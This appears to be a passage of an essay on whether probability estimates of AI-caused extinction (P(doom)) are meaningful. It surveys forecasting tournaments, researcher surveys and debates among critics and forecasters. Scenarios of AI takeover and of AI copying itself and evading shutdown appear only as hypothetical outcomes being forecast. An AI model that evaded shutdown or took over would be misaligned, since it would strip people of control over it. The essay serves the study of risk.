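Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers need more than a number, because a company has to obey a restriction, whereas anyone can ignore the odds on the Kentucky Derby. The company is therefore entitled to an explanation. Their example is a rule against open releases of AI models, which would burden everyone who benefits from them. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a probability must be able to defend it in public, and can do so only if the forecaster has justified it.

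Because the stakes are so large, a cost-benefit calculation depends almost entirely on the probability, which nobody can justify. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would justify almost any measure. At 0.01%, the expected loss is 800,000. If the calculation also counts everybody who might ever be born, even a minute probability outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is.

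Some people who produce forecasts partly agree. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that a policymaker would find it very hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who explain what is going on. He still wants the numbers because, he says, people debating AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say what figure they are starting from. Economists have collected professional forecasts of inflation since the 1960s, and he would like a similar baseline for extinction. But unlike extinction forecasters, inflation forecasters find out every year how wrong they were.

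Taken strictly, the principle about controversial beliefs would forbid much of what governments do. In 1951, Sherman Kent's colleagues had no reference class for a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia and no tested model of one, but nobody would have told the State Department to ignore them. They had reasons that an official could question. This suggests that a forecast needs an argument others can inspect, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies much more to a 10% given without reasons than to a 10% given with them.

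A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replying to the essay in a personal capacity, argues that people are easier to hold accountable when they give numbers. Someone who says "negligible" is harder to prove wrong than someone who says 1%. Observers can also give less weight to people who call AI hype if its pace has repeatedly surprised them. The reply cites Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, another event without an obvious reference class. The forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while journalists and officials were still using phrases ranging from "probably won't" to "distinct possibility". Russia invaded on 24 February.

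That forecast gained its authority within about ten weeks. The accountability in the reply comes from questions like the one that forecast answered, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, rather than from P(doom).

One example in the reply has a sceptic who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Then AI helps somebody shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic goes up to one in a thousand and the worrier only to 10.2%, because the sceptic had thought such an attack 1% likely and the worrier had thought it 80% likely. The worrier's numbers are consistent, but the sceptic's are not, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one in a thousand risk after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely", but someone who works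 with probabilities for a living still missed it.

### Rejecting the numbers altogether

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of an exchange of letters about probability, he rejects any credence that is not somehow constrained by real or simulated data. Without data, he says, the number measures only how confident the speaker feels. Masrani himself researches Bayesian statistical methods, which update probabilities as data come in.

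Masrani takes his example from Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord started from what he took to be the expert community's overall view, that there is about a one in two chance of AI agents outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines answering that he too is an expert, and that his survey of the literature gives 0.00001%. A heckler then shouts that he is more expert than either of them, and that the true chance is over a thousand times greater than one half. The rules of probability exclude the heckler's figure because it exceeds 100%, but they give no way to choose between Ord's and Masrani's. Each has reported a belief, and Masrani thinks the audience has learned nothing.

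The parody is a little unfair to Ord. Masrani made his number up, whereas Ord was reporting a view he attributed to many researchers, and a survey can establish whether they hold it. But a survey can't establish that their opinions correspond to anything in the world, which is Masrani's real point.

Alexander had defended such probabilities with a story about a president who learns that a flying saucer is approaching. The president has no model of alien visits, but he will probably put the army on alert and not the banana plantations, and Alexander says this implies he judges an attack more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani denies this and says the president lists some options, criticises them with his advisers, and acts on whichever survives. The president can also think of an option that wasn't on the list. When a friend was deciding whether to leave his job, Masrani asked about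 going part-time or taking leave rather than weighing quitting against staying.

Masrani rejects P(doom) completely but still takes the danger of AI seriously. He applies the same method to AI and concludes that it deserves time and money, because his first idea, to do nothing, did not hold up to criticism from Yudkowsky and Alexander.

His method works best when criticism eliminates every option but one. The president drops the banana plantations because alerting them wouldn't accomplish anything, but that is already an opinion, without a number, about what aliens are likely to want. When a government divides a budget between pandemics and AI, both options survive criticism. It has to decide how much more one matters than the other, and people will discuss what is more or less likely whether or not anyone attaches a percentage.

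Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the predictions can't be tested. She told CNN that science requires falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a similar argument from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In that reconstruction, he argues that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that the case for AI doom contradicts itself because it requires an AI that can destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or blind rule-following leads it astray. The charge of contradiction is weak, since a system can be very good at achieving its goals and still have the wrong goals.

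Falsifiability is harder to judge. "AI will kill everyone by September 2036" is falsifiable, because anyone alive that October would know it was false. But Hubinger only put the chance above 10%, and he may well expect humanity to survive. Survival wouldn't contradict his estimate, just as one dry day doesn't contradict an 80% chance of rain. The reassuring claim that AI will never kill everyone does worse on Khlaaf's test, because only extinction could refute it, and nobody would be alive to observe that.

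Her complaint applies more strongly to the stories behind the numbers. When Elon Musk says that SpaceX will put people on Mars in five to seven years, a reporter can ask whether the company has a lander. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome but considers the exact method unimportant, because a self-improving AI would find methods that people can't imagine. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, explained to CNN why an AI would find it very hard to make and spread a deadly virus. Soares's forecast doesn't depend on viruses, so Xing's objection doesn't weaken it. Xing calls such reasoning "handwaving" and thinks it is fine for casual conversation, but that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence.

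### How far the answer moves with the question

If stated probabilities of extinction measured even a settled opinion, changing the form of the question would not alter them much. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate was 2% for extinction by AI before 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Karger remarks that these estimates fell so neatly between those of the superforecasters and the experts that he wondered whether the researchers had needed either group.

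The researchers then asked the same people again, with two changes. They showed them eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, which is a hundredth of the chance given for being killed by lightning. The median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million.

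It isn't clear which answer was better. The lightning example may have taught people what small probabilities look like. It may also have given them a tiny number to imitate, and the "1 in X" format encourages a large X. The researchers changed the examples and the format together, so the result doesn't show how much each one mattered. Karger's explanation is that people who give a low figure often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If so, both answers mean little more than "small". He says the result should also make people cautious about relying on the superforecasters' and experts' figures, although nobody had tried the second format on them.

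AI researchers are more used to numbers, and AI Impacts has asked them about extinction in several surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading venues and were randomly given different versions of the question. One version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%. The median was 10% for a second version, which asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same result, and 5% for the third, the hundred-year version.

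Respondents were randomly divided into similar groups, and each person saw only one version of the question. The group asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI put its probability at 10%, higher than the group asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in any way. Losing control is only one of those ways, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. No individual was inconsistent, because nobody answered both versions. When one person's answers contain this mistake, psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy, and a common explanation is that a specific story is easier to picture than a general one.

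A factor of two is small compared with a factor of 600,000, though, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* presents the similar medians as evidence that the result is robust. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, also disputes the suggestion that researchers say 5% when they mean something minute. She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. The public sample is something of a counterexample, because its median for extinction from all causes was exactly 5% before it became 1 in 15 million. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, that it may not occur among people with a quantitative education, and that nobody has shown the smaller answers to be more reliable. These are fair points, and giving AI researchers the lightning example too would settle the question.

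Another of Grace's defences also supports the critics. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention the complaint that worried researchers were more likely to do so. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention extinction, and that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the figure, but it also means that people who had discussed the subject a few times at most gave the same median answer as respondents overall. Since the number barely depends on how much thought went into it, it looks more like a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" than a measurement.

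AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024. The commentator Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, a quarter gave 25% or more, and some gave 100%. The median may have doubled because AI had improved, though one of the 2023 wordings had already produced a median of 10%. Other answers had moved sharply without any change of wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records that the median date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

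The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from a Harvard audience that answered an adapted version of the 5% question, against 16.2% for the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, the question had an added note about AI development going "unimpeded", and people picked from bands instead of typing a number. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

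*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. Their median was 10.0%, and nine in ten of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' ran from 0 to 100%. Extra reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates. The decimal place and narrow range make these results look more like measurements than anything people have produced, but the models were trained on much the same human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

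### Multiplying guesses

Harford jokes that people make up a single number for P(doom) because keeping every strand of the question in mind is vexing. The obvious remedy is to give each strand its own probability and multiply. A blogger did this in June 2025, after a live debate with a man who puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%. The blogger gave a 15% chance that AI would not match humans by 2040, a 20% chance that researchers could solve the problem of making a superintelligence obey its makers, and so on, and combined these into a 30.63% probability of doom. He then multiplied that by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't act as if they were worried either, which left 2.76%.

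He admitted that one of his inputs rested on "nothing but vibes", and he warned readers that his answer fell in the middle of the 1 to 5% range he had believed before he began. He also made an error by multiplying a probability by his three Bayes factors, which apply to odds. A Bayes factor is a measure of how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. A probability of 30.63% is odds of 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by all three factors gives 0.040 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%.

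The doubt about the factors matters far more than the slip. The 0.2 came from a study in which sceptical forecasters gave estimates of about 0.1%, but Karger says the study brought together a concerned group and a sceptical one to accentuate their disagreement. So the sceptics' figure can't represent superforecasters in general. Removing that factor raises the answer from 3.8% to about 17%. The factors may also overlap, since some superforecasters are presumably unworried because past prophecies failed.

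Suppose a person gives each of five steps to catastrophe a 60% chance and multiplies them to get 7.776%. If every guess was 1.5 times too high, the true chances are 40% and the product is about 1%. If every guess was 1.5 times too low, they are 90% and the product is about 59%. Either way, the original product is off by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The digits after the decimal point in 7.776% come from the multiplication and carry no information about the world.

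If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by a factor of 1.5, the product is off by a factor of 7.6 at worst. If each guess is equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors usually cancel in part. Out of 32 cases, the product is off by a factor of 1.5 in 20 cases, by about 3.4 in 10 cases, and by 7.6 in 2 cases. But the errors probably cancel less when one person makes all the guesses, because an optimist about AI will tend to be optimistic at every step.

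The number of steps also affects the result. Five steps at 80% give 33%, and ten steps at 80% give 11%. Someone who splits the same story into more steps should give each one a higher probability, so that the total stays the same. But 80% feels like a generous answer to almost any question, so a longer list will tend to produce a smaller P(doom). Writing the steps down still lets a reader see which guess matters most, as with Bengio's formula, but it doesn't make the total more accurate than the guesses.

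### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the stated figures may be too high, because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They admit in a note that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive. They leave them out because high estimates are being used to argue for policies that restrict freedom, and they think the people making that argument have a greater duty to justify their numbers, including against the charge of bias. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if anyone used those to argue for restrictions.

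One reader of the essay asked whether the uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know. The Metaculus employee made the same point by asking "by how much?" Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes a similar inconsistency from Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford. She writes that the superforecasters, whose figures are low, are probably closer to the truth, and then that predictions of AI catastrophe vary widely "because we are clueless".

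The burden-of-proof argument doesn't justify confidence in a low estimate. It is a good rule, within its limits, for deciding when a government may coerce people, but it doesn't bear on how likely the catastrophe is, just as a jury's acquittal for lack of evidence doesn't establish that the defendant is innocent. Showing that Hubinger's 10% has no method behind it doesn't support LeCun's 0.01%, which has no method behind it either.

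People can also dispute who should carry the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor treat building AI as a freedom and regulation as interference with it, which puts the burden on those who want to regulate. In medicine the burden is on the company, which must show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Véliz observes that the people who bear most of the risk from AI don't make the decisions about it, and compares AI executives to bankers before the 2008 crash. If a company wants to build something that many researchers think has a real chance of killing everybody, the public might reasonably ask for the company's estimate of that chance and the reasons behind it.

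The burden of proof should also depend on a policy's downsides. Karger suggests working out a decision twice, once with the superforecasters' figure of about 0.3% and once with the experts' 3%, to see whether the answer changes. A law requiring companies to report dangerous incidents would probably be worth having at either figure, so its supporters don't need to defend a P(doom). A ban on training larger models might be justified at 3% but not at 0.3%, so its supporters would need a better reason than the number.

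## Whether one figure exposes disagreement or hides it

Two people can agree for years that AI is "a serious risk" without noticing that one means 2% and the other 60%. If they both state a figure, they find out at once. This is the most practical reason to ask anyone for a P(doom), and it is plausible, since Sherman Kent's colleagues read the same phrase as anything from 20% to 80%. It is also why Ezra Karger wants a published baseline for extinction, so that anyone can say how much more or less worried they are.

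The figures can also mislead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put his P(doom) at about 12% in August 2025 and his probability of human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A LessWrong commenter who thought this was overconfident gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. Their P(doom)s differ by a factor of five, but they almost agree about extinction by 2050. The commenter must think that AI will probably ruin humanity's future after 2050 or without killing everyone.

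### One person, two true answers

Isaac King wants people to stop talking about P(doom) because they mean such different events by "doom" that they end up talking past each other. Two people may believe they disagree about whether anybody could control an advanced AI when they actually disagree about whether anybody will build one this century. King also thinks the term has become a badge of membership among people who worry about AI, which gives them a reason to state a high figure even if they don't believe it. He still wants people to use probabilities more often, starting with harmless subjects such as whether they will go to a party tonight.

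Paul Christiano published a breakdown of his own views in April 2023 because people kept asking him for one number and misunderstanding it. By "powerful AI" he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces most of the estimates, which fit together like this:

| How things go wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| An AI that people built takes over | 15% |
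| That AI doesn't take over, but it builds a smarter one that does | 7% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity spoils its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| **Humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |

Christiano thinks that about half of the takeovers, 11 of 22 percentage points, would kill most people within ten years. Adding the 9 points for other causes gives a 20% chance that most people die. He can therefore truthfully give his P(doom) as 20% or 46%, depending on whether the questioner cares about mass death or the loss of a good future. The 20% isn't quite a probability of extinction, since he defined "most" as more than half.

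The press reported both answers. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, quoted him giving a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most people dead. The Independent put the chance of "doom" at 50% in a May 2023 headline. Someone who saw only the headlines might conclude that he had changed his mind or had no settled view.

The breakdown corrected at least one misunderstanding. A reader whose figure was 80 to 90% had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and wrote that the two of them were closer than they had seemed. Another reader listed some quick estimates, noticed that many were close to Christiano's, and guessed that this mostly reflected how uninformative such numbers are.

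Christiano would probably sympathize somewhat with that. He told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything. He also said that only the 15% for a takeover by AI that people built had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that. The difference between 20% and 22% in his list is therefore meaningless, and the difference between 20% and 46%, though important, comes entirely from the definition.

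### Hinton's own view and his adjusted view

Geoffrey Hinton has also given two figures, but for the same event. In June 2024 he gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10 to 20% as his overall estimate, which considered everything, including that other well-informed people are much less worried. Most lists include only the lower figure.

Adjusting a probability for other people's opinions is sensible for someone who has to decide what to do, but less helpful to a listener who wants to know what each expert thinks. Suppose one researcher's own reasoning leads to 60% and another's to 2%, and each gives the other's opinion as much weight as their own. Both will now say 31%. They still disagree about every argument, but an audience that hears only the adjusted figures will think they agree. Averaging a published list can also count some opinions twice, because adjusted figures may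 already include the opinions of other people on the list. Few speakers say whether their figure is adjusted.

### What Yudkowsky would ask instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky dislikes being asked for his P(doom), though some people assume he invented the term. In 2008 he advised against using a non-numerical procedure to produce what looks like a numerical probability. He has since said that forcing intuitions into rough odds may do violence to a person's own mind. He suggests instead asking people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, because the answer reveals how they think things work.

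He has a point, because two people can give the same figure and still have a disagreement that his question would bring out immediately. Of two people who both say 30%, one may think that companies should test their models before release, and the other that governments must forbid anyone to train larger ones. One LessWrong commenter described an argument about the value of free speech that went nowhere until the two sides discussed specific rules for social media, on which they quickly agreed.

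But asking for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction assumes that a policy either prevents it or doesn't. Most policies would only make extinction less likely, and several partial measures might together succeed where no single one would. Another commenter compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years. Asking whether a treaty would cut the risk from 30% to 20% or from 30% to 1% means asking for probabilities again, and Yudkowsky himself gave a reporter a probability of 99.5%.

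### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large test of how stated numbers affect a conversation, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or extinction in general. They forecast first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

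The organisers asked everyone about outcomes by 2100. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and asked about extinction separately.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% (all fields) | 9% |
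| Extinction from any cause | 6% (all fields) | 1% |

Everybody answered the same questions, so the disagreement was real. The ambiguity of "doom" can't explain why the AI experts' probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. How specific the disagreement was to AI depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The institute reported that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%, so the experts' figure was more than seven times as high there too. People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile humanity is in general.

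Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with payment for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when there is little danger of the outcome embarrassing them. They note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

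That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. A person can, without contradiction, expect nothing dramatic by 2030 and a disaster by 2100, and would then give extreme long-range forecasts. The search for confirming evidence would also explain why the superforecasters didn't change their estimates, so it doesn't favour their lower figure. The overestimate of other people's worry is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that some participants had mistaken the opinions of their own circle for those of well-informed people in general.

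Participants gave more mundane reasons in the comments on the announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had never changed anyone's mind, or their own, in a comment thread where people write hours apart, and had wanted to set up calls. The dropout rate was 19% for the superforecasters and 51% for the experts. About 42% of the experts who took part had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members prioritize extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the 3% may not be what AI experts in general would say, and the experts who dropped out might have been easier or harder to persuade.

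### Looking for the questions that divide people

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting eleven "sceptics", who had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament, and eleven "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Most of the concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. For eight weeks the two groups argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

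At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, which had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments. The sceptics' own starting estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3%, a thirty-million-fold difference that is far larger than the ratio between the two groups' medians.

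The researchers mainly wanted to find "cruxes", meaning questions that would change people's minds if they knew the answer. They and the participants thought of about 250. For the most promising 37, each participant estimated how likely the event was and what the probability of an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From these two answers the researchers worked out what the person would believe if it didn't happen. These are the medians for five of the questions:

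| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
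| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that a technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The last row shows the widest disagreement about an event, but neither side's median estimate of the risk depended on the answer. It was one of six questions whose answers, by the researchers' measure, would give the median participant on either side no information about the risk. Another was whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year. The researchers expected the question about independent testers to reduce the disagreement most. For the median pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic, they expected its answer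 to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%. They estimate that no single question they tried would explain more than about 5 to 10% of the disagreement.

Such small effects have a mathematical explanation. A person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't believe there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise the figure to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A question can settle a dispute only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues give an ideal hypothetical case. One person gives extinction a 1% chance and another gives it 40%. Both think it would be about 90% likely if AI caused explosive economic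 growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which the first person puts at 1% and the second at 44%, so by 2030 they will nearly agree about extinction.

Hardly anything in the real study looked like that. The concerned group put the chance that testers would find dangerous abilities at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. But even if testers did find them, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe would still be 25 times the sceptics'. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the institute's summary, adds that if one question could have removed most of the disagreement, the two sides would probably have disagreed less to begin with.

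Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned participants, these people were the alignment researchers in the table, and for the sceptics they were the superforecasters from the earlier tournament. The sceptics' median would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster reached 5%. The study's researchers suspect that participants trusted colleagues to react sensibly to news that nobody could foresee, but participants may also have wanted to keep agreeing with them. Either way, a good part of each person's figure seems to depend on the opinions of people they already agree with.

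The quick estimates were also unstable. The researchers asked the question about independent testers twice, in nearly the same words. The concerned participants' median probability was 40% when they had ten minutes and 25% when they had about an hour.

In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments in much the same terms that the other side used, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both sides also expected powerful AI, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance, and the concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned participants' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over a thousand years, the median probability of a broader set of outcomes, including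 a halving of the population or a collapse in people's wellbeing, was 40% among the concerned participants and 30% among the sceptics.

The wider disagreement was about which kinds of reasoning to trust. The sceptics started from the world's usually slow pace of change, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they believed in it. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Nobody could have inferred this from the figures 0.1% and 25% without hearing people explain their reasons. The estimates for particular events also helped by ruling out other explanations, such as different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive.

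Some of the sceptics were more worried than one would guess from their figures. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to treat a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity differently from a 25% chance, because both were far too high. On that view, two people whose P(doom)s differ by a factor of 25 could support the same law.

The precise definition also had the drawback of excluding an AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless, an outcome that makes up a large part of Christiano's 46%. An event counted as an existential catastrophe only if it caused extinction, or left either the world economy below a trillion dollars a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. One reader of the institute's summary thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and that emphasizing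 it might be misleading. But the definition explains only part of the gap between the two groups. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

### A range instead of a number

Some people refuse to give a single figure because it conceals so much. Lists of P(doom)s show Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, at 10 to 90%. The range comes from what he wrote in August 2022 about what would happen if somebody developed transformative AI very soon. He said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in that case below 10% or above 90%. The range describes which opinions he considered defensible, not how worried he was, and it applies only if such an AI arrives soon.

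Aaronson's range of 5 to 50% depends on how one defines doom, and Christiano's 33 to 66% reflects how his answer changes from day to day. A range without an explanation is as ambiguous as a single figure, but it can still be useful. For example, Karnofsky's range excludes LeCun's estimate if both apply to the same circumstances, and a government that would adopt a measure as readily at 10% as at 90% doesn't need a more exact estimate.

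A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complains that people who see a range remember its lowest number. The commenter's example is 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which said in 2017 that the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a hundred years was between 1% and 10%, even though the commenter believed more than 80% of specialists would have put it above 10%. This is one person's impression, but anyone who publishes a range could guard against this by saying which part of it they find most likely.

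### Separate estimates for separate conditions

Splitting the figure is more informative, for example into the probability that people build an AI more capable than themselves and the probability of catastrophe if they do. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing the follow-up study's final medians by the probability of powerful AI gives about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% ÷ 0.90) and 23% for the concerned participants (20% ÷ 0.88). Dividing medians is only approximate, but the split clearly hardly changes the gap, so views on whether powerful AI will arrive this century explain little of the disagreement.

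The method depends on people meaning the same thing by the condition. A commenter on Christiano's breakdown put the chance of catastrophe above 95% if efforts to govern AI failed. Christiano replied that he would give about 50% for a takeover if nobody made any effort to avoid one, compared with his unconditional 15% for a takeover by AI that people build. The commenter then explained that the 95% assumed that whatever measures people tried would prove inadequate. The two figures therefore had different conditions, though they had seemed to show a disagreement about how hard AI is to control. Catastrophe is nearly certain almost by definition if the measures are inadequate, and Christiano could have agreed with that without changing his mind. He also doubted that "no effort" was a coherent condition, since companies want their products to behave and would take some precautions anyway.

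People also tend to drop the conditions when they repeat the number. One proposal on LessWrong was to ask for P(doom) "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". Another commenter objected that nobody will build a superintelligence with present techniques, so the answer might greatly exaggerate the actual risk, and that somebody would inevitably quote it as a forecast. Irving's 50%, which assumes that somebody creates a superintelligence, could be misquoted in the same way.

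### A probability with its basis attached

Intelligence analysts also report their "confidence" in a probability. Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who worked together on the study of rounded forecasts, have argued that the term combines three things an official would want to know separately: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much the estimate is likely to change with new information.

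The evidence behind an estimate, the disagreement among experts and the prospect of new information all vary independently of the probability. An analyst who says 50% about a secret weapons programme may be relying on one informant, may have colleagues at 20% and 80%, and may expect satellite photographs next week. An official who knew all this might do well to wait for the photographs.

The follow-up study collected most of the information needed for such a statement about AI. A typical concerned participant could have said, "I put the probability at about 20% by 2100, mainly for theoretical reasons. Estimates from people who have studied the subject as long as I have range from far below 1% to above 50%. If several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, I would go down to about 6%, and if two major powers went to war, I would go up to 40%. If independent testers found that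 AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, my estimate would hardly change." A typical sceptic could have said, "I put the probability at about 0.1%, because I have seen no convincing demonstration of the danger and killing everyone is very hard. If independent testers found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, I would go up to 1%."

Each statement takes about half a minute at most to say. A listener who hears both learns that a finding by independent testers would raise the sceptic's estimate tenfold and barely change the other person's, which the listener could not have learned from the figures 0.1% and 20% alone.

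## Whether a forecasting record could ever test an estimate of a rare catastrophe

If a sceptic puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried colleague puts it at 20%, a listener may hear all their reasons and still not know whom to believe. If they were weather forecasters, the listener could compare their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do this for extinction. They cite the lack of similar cases, and also argue mathematically that a forecasting record can't show who overestimates the probability of very rare events.

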